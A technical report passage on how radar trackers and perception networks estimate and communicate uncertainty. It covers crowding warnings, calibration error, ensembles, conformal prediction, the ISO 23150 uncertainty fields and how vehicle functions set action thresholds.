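The test labels scenes by head count. The limit of three people was an expectation about the radar, and Ott and colleagues do not report how the tracking error changes with each added person. Four people at clearly different distances may be easy to track, while two people side by side may merge. A warning for the merged pair would count as false, and no warning for the four would count as a miss. The score of 72% could therefore understate or overstate how well the warning predicts tracking errors.

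Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that such monitors should be judged by how well they catch wrong outputs. In their experiments with standard data sets, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and the scores did not identify the best monitor for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that training data, which are familiar by definition, often contain examples that the network gets wrong. Conversely, some changes in the data do no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, therefore use disagreement between models to detect only changes that lower performance.

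The group could have run the better test on the Infineon tracker by checking whether the reward was lower in frames with a warning. It had the true positions from the cameras and computed a reward for the test rooms.

That check matters because Ott and colleagues report a puzzling rise in the critic's mean estimate as the number of people increases. The reward is at best 0 and becomes more negative as tracking gets worse, so the estimate should fall as a room fills. Their plots may show the size of the penalty without its sign. The reward may also really be higher in a crowd, because the count error is relative. Missing one person out of one lowers the reward by 1, but missing one out of five lowers it by only 0.2. In that case, a high estimate would indicate scenes where the tracker scores well. Or the heads may mostly reproduce the brightness of the image.

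If the warning depends on how bright the radar image is, anything besides people that brightens the image could set it off. Subtracting the average over chirps removes furniture but not moving curtains, which Ott and colleagues mention as a source of false targets. Distance has a larger effect, because a person at 1.5 metres returns about 50 times as much power as the same person at 4 metres. Unless the software corrects for distance, which the paper does not mention, one person near the radar could look like a crowd. Conversely, a group of people sitting still would lose much of its signal in the subtraction.

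A fair test of the warning would compare crowded and uncrowded frames of equal brightness. Comparing the warning with two simple baselines, a threshold on brightness alone and a radar people counter, would also help. Ott and colleagues compare their tracking with other methods, but they don't do the same for the warning.

### A threshold chosen on the test data

The value α = 0.17 gave the highest F1, apparently on the same test rooms that produced the score. Because only one number was tuned, this probably raised the score only slightly for these two rooms, but the score is weak evidence of performance in a third. If the predictions follow a bell curve, 43% of frames lie above a threshold set 0.17 standard deviations above the mean. If more reflective walls in another room raised every prediction by half a standard deviation, 63% would lie above the same threshold.

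Newer work on similar alarms separates these steps. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) injected nine kinds of fault into a simulated spacecraft landing and compared eight detectors. One detector measured disagreement among networks that predict the craft's next state. It scored a faulty moment higher than a normal one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to catch 95% of faulty moments, it also raised false alarms in 64% of normal ones. With its preset threshold, it took an average of 132 time steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334.

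The same researchers then tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the detectors, set the thresholds and measured the results on separate recordings. Disagreement among networks scored 86%, a detector that compared a single network's prediction with what happened next scored 91%, and the best detector scored 96%. Disagreement scored lower partly because it doesn't use what happened next.

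These networks predict states, not rewards, and the tasks are far from radar. Still, the result suggests an alternative to Infineon's prediction heads that uses values every Kalman filter already computes. The squared difference between measurement and prediction, divided by the difference's expected variance S, should average 1 for each measured quantity. A persistently higher value means the filter no longer fits the scene. This check would miss two merged people, whose combined echo can move as smoothly as one person's, so it could supplement the heads but might not replace them.

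### What a road radar would have to show again

Ott and colleagues leave different radar positions, devices and settings to future work, so the method had yet to be tested on a second indoor radar. The first author's dblp publication list, *Julius Ott*, runs to October 2024 and includes later radar papers, but no title suggests a further test of the warning. Newer studies have taken up parts of the idea. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement between critics to flag unfamiliar conditions, and Oechslin and Barth (2025) report that reinforcement learning improved tracking accuracy in an adaptive radar. Neither study tests a crowding warning in traffic.

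In a moving car, the link between brightness and crowding would probably fail first. Guardrails and parked vehicles move relative to the radar, so subtracting the average over chirps no longer removes them. An empty tunnel could then produce a brighter image than a crossing full of pedestrians. Developers would need a measure that separates clutter from road users and corrects for distance, such as the number of neighbours within one resolution cell.

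One warning for the whole image is also too coarse. A dense crowd on the pavement may not matter to cruise control if the lane ahead is clear, but two pedestrians in the lane who are merged into one target matter a great deal. The warning would have to apply to a region or a track, and come early enough for the vehicle to respond. The right response depends on the driving function that receives the warning.

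Another weakness is that the actor and the critic work from the same radar image and brightness statistics. If glare from a metal wall leads the actor to choose bad settings, it may also distort the critic's estimate, and the tracker could get worse without a warning. A simple supervisor could limit the damage by keeping each setting within tested bounds and returning to the expert's values when a separate check fails.

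Even perfect tracker settings would help only a little if most errors arise before the tracker. *ModTrack* (Iyer et al., 2026) ran one unchanged tracker on the RadarScenes road recordings. With a simple, untrained method for picking out moving objects, the tracker scored 42.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines labelling and tracking. With hand-made labels instead, it scored 76.9. Detection quality limited the tracker in that test, and no gate or noise setting can separate two people whose echoes have already merged.

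When echoes merge, the tracker could report a group instead of individuals. *Grouped Target Tracking and Seamless People Counting* (2025) tracks people who are close together as a group and counts them, using an indoor radar with 15 virtual channels and an angular resolution of 7.6 degrees. On a road, a group track would give an emergency braking system the rough position of people ahead. It would be less useful to a planner that has to predict whether one of them is about to step into the lane.

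## Overconfident radar networks and how their confidence is corrected

The Infineon crowding warning is a single output for a whole room, whereas most trained classifiers attach a confidence to every answer, such as 95% for a pedestrian. A tracker could use that confidence directly if it matched how often the answers are right, but for radar networks it often does not, especially on data unlike the training recordings.

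### Seven objects in two scenes

Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), at Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, studied the uncertainty of radar object classifiers in *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*. They repeatedly drove a test car with a radar on its front bumper through a static scene containing a car, a construction barrier, a motorbike, a baby carriage, a bicycle, a pedestrian and a stop sign. They then cut out the part of the signal around each object and trained a small network on about 192,000 of these samples to name the object.

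They then tested the network under three kinds of stress:

- **Changed conditions:** a second scene had the objects in other places, new driving patterns and, for some classes, different objects, such as another model of car.
- **Corrupted signals:** the group distorted the radar data artificially at three levels of severity.
- **Unknown objects:** five objects, including sandbags and concrete blocks, belonged to none of the seven classes.

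On a new drive through the first scene, the network classified 82% of the samples correctly. In the second scene it classified only 59% correctly, yet its average confidence in its wrong answers was 85%, compared with 82% in the first scene. Distorting the signals cut accuracy to 76%, 51% and 37%, while confidence stayed high. The network was also very confident about the unknown objects, even though any answer it gave for them had to be wrong.

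### Calibration error

A calibrated network that gives 100 answers at 95% confidence should get about 95 of them right. If only 80 are right, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts all answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

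If the same network gives another 300 answers at 60% confidence, and 171 of them (57%) are right, that group has a gap of 3 points. The calibration error is then 100/400 × 15 + 300/400 × 3 = 6 points.

A low calibration error does not make a network useful. If 40% of the objects in a street are cars, a network that always answers "car" at 40% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The Bosch network had a calibration error of 11.7 points in the first scene and 30.7 in the second. Because it was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, its average confidence in the second scene must have been about 90%. A developer without labels who trusted that number would have expected an error rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 41%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds the same bias in radar detectors and, instead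 of relying on confidence, compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix of labels in the training data. This comparison misses errors that cancel out, as when a network mistakes as many pedestrians for cyclists as cyclists for pedestrians.

### Correcting confidence after training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, the temperature T:

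probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all classes of exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the scores for car, bicycle and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0. With T = 1, the network is 94% confident that the object is a car. With T = 2, its confidence falls to 74%. The developer runs the trained network on labelled data it was not trained on and chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

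Patel and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two more flexible corrections. I-Max sorts confidences into bins and gives each bin a corrected value. The other fits a correction curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions.

| Correction | Calibration error, first scene | Calibration error, second scene | Confidence in wrong answers, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
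| None | 11.7 points | 30.7 points | 85% |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4 points | 22.4 points | 74% |
| I-Max | 1.1 points | 15.5 points | 66% |
| Gaussian process | 1.9 points | 13.4 points | 62% |

The two flexible methods removed most of the error in the first scene but only about half in the second. Even after the best correction, the error in the second scene was larger than the uncorrected error in the first. The group had fitted all the corrections on 2,446 samples from the first scene. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that methods like temperature scaling assume the fitting data come from the same distribution as the data in use.

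Newer radar networks have similar problems. *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates human poses from radar, had calibration errors of 8 to 19 points before correction and 2.7 in a calibrated version. *You Only Flow Once* (2026) compared radar pose networks and found two models severely overconfident and a third well calibrated.

Confidence corrections for other sensors also weaken when conditions change. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, corrected a lidar detector's confidence with a separate curve for each object class. This cut the calibration error from 15.5 points to 1.9 on ordinary data. On artificially corrupted data, the same curves cut it from 22.5 points to 7.1, while a single curve for all classes cut it to 15.7.

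Their own method also adjusts the confidence according to how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those from training. The error on corrupted data fell only slightly further, to 6.9 points.

### Ensembles and evidential networks

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, as those of the Infineon tracker's prediction heads do. Suppose three networks estimate an object's direction as 10, 12 and 17 degrees. The average is 13 degrees, and the standard deviation is about 3 degrees. If each network also predicts a standard deviation of 4 degrees for measurement noise, the variances add, and the combined standard deviation is about √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees. If the estimates were −10, 12 and 37 degrees, the average would still be 13, but the combined standard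 deviation would be about 20.

Ensembles multiply the computation, and in a crowded scene it is hard to tell which detections belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran six camera detectors and merged their lists of objects by position. Merging often combined neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, into one. Average precision fell from 38 to 33, and calibration did not improve.

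An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer instead of a probability. To get probabilities, the software adds 1 to each amount and divides each result by the sum of the results. The uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by the same sum. The table shows a network that decides whether a patch of radar signal contains zero, one or two objects.

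| Evidence for none / one / two | Probability of one object | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 27 / 0 | 93% | 10% |
| 0 / 15 / 12 | 53% | 10% |
| 0 / 3 / 0 | 67% | 50% |
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 33% | 100% |

In the second row, the network has plenty of conflicting evidence, as it might when two echoes partly merge. In the last row, it has no evidence, which should happen with unfamiliar inputs. Training rewards evidence for the right answer and usually penalises evidence for wrong ones. *Invascal* (2026) reports that, on lidar data, this penalty was the main influence on calibration and could make the stated uncertainty worse by making the network too cautious.

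### Two cars side by side

Kulkarni and Reddy compared an ensemble of three networks with an evidential network on neighbouring objects. They simulated a 77 GHz radar with 16 virtual channels and placed pairs of cars 10 to 75 metres away, with the two cars in each pair 5 to 20 degrees apart. The evidential network had the same basic design as the ensemble's networks but different outputs.

| Simulated data like the training data | Ensemble | Evidential network |
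|---|---|---|
| Direction within 5 degrees, one car | 87% | 68% |
| Direction within 5 degrees, two cars | 80% | 74% |
| Two cars counted as one | 5% to 7% (each network alone) | 9% |

In two published examples, the cars were 5 degrees apart in one and 4 in the other, but the ensemble placed them 12 degrees apart in both. The average separation in training was 12.5 degrees, so the networks may default to a typical gap when the echoes merge. At 50 metres, 12 degrees is a gap of more than 10 metres, so a planner could treat the space between two side-by-side cars as free. The ensemble did report a spread of about 6 degrees per car, which hinted at the error.

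Kulkarni and Reddy then moved the cars to 80 metres with a weak signal, and added distortions similar to those from reflected paths. They scored each case by a combined risk, the square root of the sum of both cars' squared direction errors and squared stated spreads.

A risk-coverage curve shows how average risk changes as the system answers a larger share of cases instead of setting them aside. On the distorted data, the ensemble's risk stayed near 10 degrees up to about 45% coverage and then rose steeply, while the evidential network's started at about 22 degrees and rose gradually. Averaged over all coverage levels, the ensemble's risk was lower than the evidential network's on familiar data (9 degrees against 18) and slightly higher on the distorted data (37 against 34). A driving function that sets aside half of its radar targets would have to decide how to treat them, since some may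 be real cars.

In another test, Kulkarni and Reddy replaced up to half of the antenna channels with noise and measured how well the risk separated disturbed signals from ordinary ones. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed signal has a higher risk than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 97% to 99% for the evidential network and 94% to 96% for the ensemble.

These results are weaker evidence about confidence than they seem, because the risk includes the true error. For one car, an answer that is 10 degrees off with a stated spread of 2 degrees has the same risk as one that is 2 degrees off with a stated spread of 10, although the first is dangerously overconfident and the second is merely cautious. A car on the road has no access to the true direction, so it could not compute this score. A more useful test would rank cases by stated spread alone and check whether the errors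 rank highest. The study also does not report calibration error for either method.

### Inputs that a network cannot rebuild

Another approach uses an autoencoder, rather than the classifier's confidence, to check whether an input resembles the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. It learns to rebuild the kind of data it was trained on, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar input.

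In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) trained an autoencoder on 20,000 frames of a single person walking, recorded with an Infineon indoor radar. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid of distance and speed, split into four patches so that the network learns local detail. They then added eight kinds of moving object in four new rooms, including a table fan, swinging laundry and a robot vacuum cleaner. The network's reconstruction error separated these objects from the walking person with an AUROC of 89%. A second score, computed only from the network's compressed codes, reached 91%. The best method borrowed from image recognition reached 90%, while several others were no better than guessing.

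*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes how developers can set the alarm threshold from familiar data alone by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, similar to CFAR thresholds in ordinary radar processing. That rate holds only while ordinary traffic continues to look like the data used to set the threshold.

Such a detector could miss merged echoes, because the pattern from two pedestrians may be so similar to the pattern from one that the autoencoder would reconstruct it well.

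### Good calibration on average, poor calibration in a crowd

A calibration error measured on ordinary traffic can hide a large error in a small subset. Suppose a detector reports 10,000 objects at 90% confidence:

| Situation | Objects reported | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 9,500 | 8,700 (92%) | 2 points too cautious |
| Crowds | 500 | 300 (60%) | 30 points overconfident |
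| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 0 points |

The detector is perfectly calibrated overall, but 40% of its reports in crowds are wrong. If it moves to a city centre where half of all reports come from crowds, only 76% will be right, and the overall gap between its confidence and its accuracy will grow to 14 points, even though the network has not changed. The same applies to a tracker's existence probabilities.

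*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that the calibration error of camera detectors varied with an object's size and rose towards the edge of the image. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) found that radar detectors trained only on highways transferred poorly to urban and rural roads, and named traffic density as one of the differences between these road types. It measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a confidence correction fitted on highways would be subject to the same change in conditions.

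Developers can compute the calibration error separately for each level of density and clutter, as with missed pedestrians, if they have enough labelled crowds.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Conformal prediction replaces the network's stated confidence with an error range measured on real cases. Suppose a developer has 99 cases with known positions that the network did not train on, sorts the network's position errors by size, and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres. The system then reports every new position as accurate to within 0.8 metres. If a new case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it falls within the range at least 90% of the time. For n cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the limit is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

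The conformal prediction guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works, but it requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A calibration set from quiet roads and a new case from a crowded crossing are not exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the guarantee fails when harder cases become more common than they were in the calibration data.

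Developers can calibrate a detector separately for each condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, did this for a camera detector, lowering its confidence threshold until it missed at most 20% of objects on average. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. With separate thresholds, it missed 19% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 2 to 6 false alarms per image. On another data set, with a threshold from clear days, the miss rate at night was 28% to 36%. Separate night thresholds met the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for automatic braking.

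This approach assumes that cases are exchangeable within each condition and that the car can recognise the condition while driving. Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. A radar would have a similar problem with crowds, because merged echoes make a crowd look smaller than it is, so the car could apply the threshold meant for light traffic. The camera detector also failed to find 11% to 18% of objects at any threshold, so no threshold could guarantee a lower miss rate.

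Even rare conditions require many calibration images, because the method adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1) for n images. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% in a given condition, a developer needs at least 99 images of it with no missed objects.

Other variants replace exchangeability with different assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | How a crowd could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted: cases that resemble the new conditions count more | Only the mix of inputs changes, and the weights are right | Crowds on the road produce different errors from crowds in the data |
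| Robust: the range is widened in advance | The change stays within a stated limit | The street is denser than the limit allows |
| Worst case: a place counts as failed if detection fails from any position in it | New places resemble the calibration places | The new place has more people or more reflecting walls |

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out the conditions for the weighted method. If 5% of the calibration cases are crowded but half of the cases on the road will be, each crowded case gets a weight of ten and each ordinary case a weight of about one half. The robust method in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) requires a bound on how far conditions can shift, which is difficult to know before entering a new city. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) uses the worst case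 because a robot's own movements change what its sensors detect. For example, a car that brakes early will detect people from different distances than a car that does not.

Detection also involves several uncertain outputs. If guarantees cover the class and the position 95% of the time each, multiplying gives about 90% coverage for both together. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that joint coverage is at least this high if the two successes are not negatively correlated. That condition is plausible, because occlusion and distance make both the class and the position harder to predict.

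Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case unless its ranges are too wide to be useful. *CHOIR* (2026) attributes the proof to Vovk and to Foygel Barber and colleagues. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) therefore concentrates on cases where a classifier is likely to be confidently wrong. This generally improved coverage of subgroups in image data but does not guarantee it for each one.

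For tracking, *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) applies conformal calibration to the Kalman filter's covariance P. In two dimensions, a 90% region should include squared distances up to 4.6, measured in units of P. If the calibration recordings give a limit of 9.2 instead, the method doubles the region's area. To cover a whole track, it uses the largest error in each recording. For a 100-frame track and a 10% failure rate, this needs at least 9 recordings, whereas calibrating each frame separately would need 999. Methods that correct themselves during use do not suit tracking, because the object's true position is never known.

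Weisman and colleagues assume that the calibration tracks and the new track are exchangeable. Their model also has one object and one measurement per step, with no clutter and no choice between detections. The simplest version keeps the shape of P and adjusts its size by an amount fixed before the drive, so the region still does not grow when the filter follows a clutter point.

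## How a radar tells the vehicle that it is unsure, and what the vehicle does

Emergency braking can use a well-calibrated confidence estimate only if the radar transmits it. The radar and the braking function often come from different companies, so they need an agreed format for sending uncertainty as well as positions. The international standard ISO 23150 provides one for the link between a car's sensors and its fusion unit, the computer that combines their data into one model of the surroundings.

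### The fields in ISO 23150

The current edition dates from June 2026 and has eight parts, which together replace a single volume from 2023. According to the general part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), the standard is meant to save development and validation effort on both sides of the interface. A radar can use the interface at two levels, sending either objects, which this report has been calling tracks, or individual detections.

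The final draft of part 2, ISO's *Road vehicles*, lists the signals for objects that could move. Several of them express some kind of doubt:

| Signal | What it expresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existence probability | How likely the object is to be real | Mandatory |
| Classification and its confidence | What the object is | Mandatory |
| Measurement status | Whether the sensor measured the object in this cycle or only predicted it | Mandatory |
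| Position error | Uncertainty of the position | Conditional, on the same terms as the position |
| Velocity error | Uncertainty of the speed in each direction | Optional |
| Track quality | Quality of the track as a whole | Optional |
| Data qualifier | Whether the host can use the whole list without restriction | Mandatory |
| Recognised objects status | Whether the sensor can process all the objects it recognises | Optional |

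The velocity error is optional, so a supplier can follow the standard and still send a sideways speed without its uncertainty. This is a problem because radar measures sideways speed poorly, and a planner needs that speed to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the lane.

Part 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles* covers individual radar detections. Besides an existence probability, a detection can have a multi-target probability, the chance that more than one object produced it. This is the closest the standard comes to a field for merged echoes. Kulkarni and Reddy's network for neighbouring objects could supply this probability. The object list has no equivalent field, so a fusion unit that receives only tracks does not get this information.

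Part 20 of ISO's *Road vehicles* adds three reports about the sensor itself. The performance report covers impairments in the observed field, such as rain, fog and snow, and impairments at the sensor, such as dirt, condensation and scratches. It divides the field of view into ranges, so dirt on the left half of a radar does not have to cast doubt on data from the right half. The health report covers defects and diagnosis for the sensor as a whole, and the calibration report covers the sensor's position on the car. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a draft of the first edition, includes performance report signals for blockage status, the probable reasons for a reduced field of view, the detection range and the maximum false positive rate.

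Under Part 20, other computers in the car can also send weather and road information to a sensor. A radar that receives a message about a tunnel ahead could raise its assumed clutter rate before the first echo from the tunnel walls arrives.

### What the standard leaves to supplier and carmaker

ISO 23150 defines what the signals mean, but not how accurate they have to be. A radar can report an existence probability of 0.9 and still conform to the standard even if only six in ten such objects are real. The standard also doesn't cover the link from the fusion unit to the driving functions, where a carmaker can lose the radar's uncertainty information by passing on a list of objects without uncertainty values.

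AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common software standards, translates these definitions into a software format in its *Specification of Sensor Interfaces* (2023). The data qualifier has ten possible values, including "normal", "reduced in view", "reduced in performance" and "invalid". The supplier and carmaker agree at design time which optional signals the sensor will send, and the choice cannot change while the car is running, so a carmaker that later wants the velocity error must go back to the supplier. The change history in AUTOSAR's 2024 release lists an update to ISO's 2021 edition but none to the 2023 edition, so the software format can lag behind the standard by years.

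Crowding has no obvious place in these reports. ISO's examples of impairments are things like weather and dirt. The lists are open-ended, so a supplier could report a crowded or reflective street as reduced performance, but none of the examples suggests doing so. The omission matters because multipath and clutter are among the causes of false, missing and unstable radar returns, according to Wu and colleagues.

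The recognised objects status measures computing capacity, so it is not a reliable warning of crowding. AUTOSAR's version has the values "normal", "close to the limits" and "limited", and the last applies when the sensor lacks the capacity to process everything it recognises. If ten pedestrians merge into four echoes, the radar has fewer objects to process, and the status stays at "normal".

Industrial safety is stricter. IEC TS 62998, a technical specification, covers sensors that protect people near machines, such as a scanner on a warehouse robot. Under it, a sensor should report confidence information with each measurement, because the machine's protective function depends on both. Suppose a robot must stop if a person may be closer than 1.5 metres, and the sensor measures 1.8 metres. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the chance that the person is too close is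 about 0.1%. At 0.2 metres it is about 7%, and the robot should probably stop. A carmaker could write a similar requirement into its contract with a radar supplier, and ISO 23150 already has fields for the confidence information.

### How a tracker can check itself

ISO defines an error as the discrepancy between a value and the true or correct one. The true value is unknown on the road, so the radar has to fill the error fields with estimates. The Kalman filter's covariance P is the natural source for these estimates, but Mehrfard and colleagues found it to be too small for two classical filters.

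They needed the true positions to find this out. A tracker in use can instead compare each new detection with its own prediction. It takes the difference z − H x⁻ from the Kalman filter's update step and measures it against the expected variance S:

d² = (z − H x⁻)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − H x⁻)

If the filter's assumptions hold and the radar measures two quantities, the chance that this normalised squared error, d², stays below a limit c is 1 − e^(−c/2), which is 95% for c = 5.99. Suppose a detection is 0.5 metres farther away than predicted, with an expected spread of 0.3 metres, and 0.9 metres to the side, with an expected spread of 0.6 metres. Then d² = (0.5/0.3)² + (0.9/0.6)² = 2.78 + 2.25 = 5.03, which is within the limit. If the distance were off by 0.9 metres, the first term alone would be 9, which is over the limit.

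A single frame above 5.99 means little, because even a well-calibrated filter should produce one in every twenty frames. The tracker therefore has to count how often it happens. Suppose it raises an alarm when at least four of the last twenty frames exceed the limit. A well-calibrated filter meets this condition in 1.6% of such windows. If the real differences are twice as large as the filter predicts, 47% of frames exceed the limit, and the alarm is nearly certain and comes after eight or nine frames on average.

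Clutter spoils this simple test in two ways. First, the gate discards detections with a d² above 9.2, so with doubled differences it removes two thirds of the excessive values before the test can count them, and they appear as missed detections instead. Second, the tracker may pick the wrong point. With the spreads in the example above, the area within the limit is about 3.4 square metres. At the dense clutter level used earlier, 0.2 false points per square metre, that area contains about 0.7 false points on average. A tracker that has lost the car completely and follows the nearest false point will still find one within the limit in about 49% of frames.

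*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022), from Ulm University, deals with this by checking the tracker's assumptions separately. Its tracker follows one object and always uses the nearest detection. An overall check combines all the assumptions and gives a single measure of tracking quality, but when that measure is poor it is unclear which assumption has failed. Three further checks narrow down the cause:

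- **Association:** whether a detection matches the track as often as it should.
- **Measurement:** whether the normalised squared errors have the expected size, given the assumed detection probability and clutter rate.
- **Clutter:** whether the number of false points per frame fits the assumed Poisson rate.

The remedy depends on the cause. Too few associations suggest that something is hiding the object, while too many false points mean that the existence probabilities were calculated with the wrong clutter rate.

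Subjective logic expresses each result as an opinion with three shares that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If r frames support a statement and s frames contradict it, the usual formula is

belief = r / (r + s + 2),  disbelief = s / (r + s + 2),  uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This is essentially the arithmetic that the evidential networks described earlier use, but the evidence comes from counting frames instead of from a network's output.

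Suppose the tracker assumes it will find a matching detection in 90% of frames but finds one in only 60%. A standard measure of conflict in subjective logic multiplies the gap between the assumed and observed rates by the certainty of the observation. The calculation uses the assumed rate for the uncertain share of the observation.

| Frames with a match | Belief | Uncertainty | Observed rate | Conflict |
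|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 43% | 29% | 69% | 15% |
| 12 of 20 | 55% | 9% | 63% | 25% |

A simple average would be 60% in both rows. The conflict is lower after five frames because there is less evidence, so a host can wait for firmer evidence before acting.

The Ulm clutter check counts false points but does not use their positions, so a frame with the usual number would pass even if they all lay along the guardrail where a cyclist is riding. Because the tracker follows only one object, it treats every other road user's echo as clutter. In a crowd, the check would probably raise a useful alarm, but the alarm would not distinguish twenty pedestrians from a metal fence.

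The detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared in 2026 support the general idea of checking predictions against outcomes. Such checks cannot catch a ghost that moves as smoothly as a real car, because its detections land where the tracker predicts.

### One existence value, two thresholds

Once the host has an existence probability, it must decide how high the value has to be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the object is real, F the cost of acting when there is nothing there, and M the cost of not acting when the object is real. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and not acting costs p × M, so acting is cheaper when

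p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this with invented costs. The unit is one needless gentle slowdown by cruise control.

| Function | Cost of acting on nothing (F) | Cost of ignoring a real object (M) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control slows gently | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Emergency braking, driver attentive | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Emergency braking, no driver | 100 | 1,250 | 7% |

Cruise control can act on weak evidence because a mistaken response does little harm. Ignoring a real object also does little harm, since the driver and the emergency system can still respond. Mistaken emergency braking is much more harmful because the car behind may not stop in time. Here a crash carries a penalty of 1,250 units, but an attentive driver prevents 98% of crashes, which reduces the expected penalty to 25 units. Without a driver, the full penalty applies and the threshold for emergency braking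 drops to 7%. A car using that threshold would brake hard for many objects that do not exist, so its designers need better evidence or an earlier, gentler response.

At an existence probability of 50%, the cruise control in the table should slow the vehicle, but the emergency braking should not yet activate. Ford's rule for stationary objects excludes this option at high speed.

The calculation also shows that poor calibration affects emergency braking more than cruise control. Suppose the tracker reports an 85% probability that each object in a crowd is real, when only half of them are. The cruise control still decides correctly, because 50% and 85% are both above its 20% threshold. The emergency braking would brake when it should not, because its threshold lies between the two.

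The host must estimate the probability that an object both exists and is in the car's path, because even a bridge above the road has an existence probability close to 100%. This estimate depends on the position error. Suppose a tracked object appears to be 0.3 metres outside the path. If the standard deviation of its sideways position is 0.3 metres, the chance that it is really inside is 16%. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the chance is 38%. With an existence probability of 95%, the combined probabilities are 15% and 36%, and only the second is above the cruise control's threshold.

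### What the host can do with doubt

Waiting for another sensor is often the least disruptive response. Suppose the radar gives an object a 50% chance of being real, and the camera finds nothing there. If the camera would detect such an object 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. At night, if the camera would detect it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. The fusion unit can account for this difference only if it also receives a report on the camera's current performance. The vehicle also keeps moving while it waits. In three frames at ten per second, it travels 4 metres at 50 km/h and 11 metres at 130 km/h. Uber's software took one second for its check.

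Keeping more distance gives the tracker that time in advance. At 100 km/h, increasing the gap to the car ahead from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds adds 28 metres and gives the tracker ten more frames to confirm or drop a doubtful object. This suits lasting causes of doubt, such as heavy rain. In dense traffic, other drivers tend to move into the gap, and each one is a new object the tracker has to separate from its neighbours.

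Limiting the car's speed keeps its stopping distance within the radar's current detection range. The table assumes a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| Current detection range | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h |
| 15 m | 39 km/h |

The range must be the one for the hardest relevant object in the current scene. A radar with 5-degree angular resolution may detect a lorry at 150 metres but be unable to separate two people standing a metre apart until they are about 11 metres away. If the host vehicle must track each person separately, 11 metres allows roughly 32 km/h, a limit that a single detection range for all objects would hide.

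Warning the driver is the obvious choice for an assistance system, and the US automatic braking rule requires it for some kinds of degradation. A warning helps only if the driver has time to look up, understand the scene and brake. The same is true of a handover, where the car prompts the driver to take back control. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h the car covers 278 metres in that time, which is beyond the range at which most radars can be used to tell whether a scene is crowded. A handover therefore suits slow changes, such as snow building up on the sensor, but not sudden ones, such as the echoes of two pedestrians merging.

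Stopping is the last resort, and where the car stops matters because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes a stationary object that other cars' cruise control may ignore.

### A network under a supervisor

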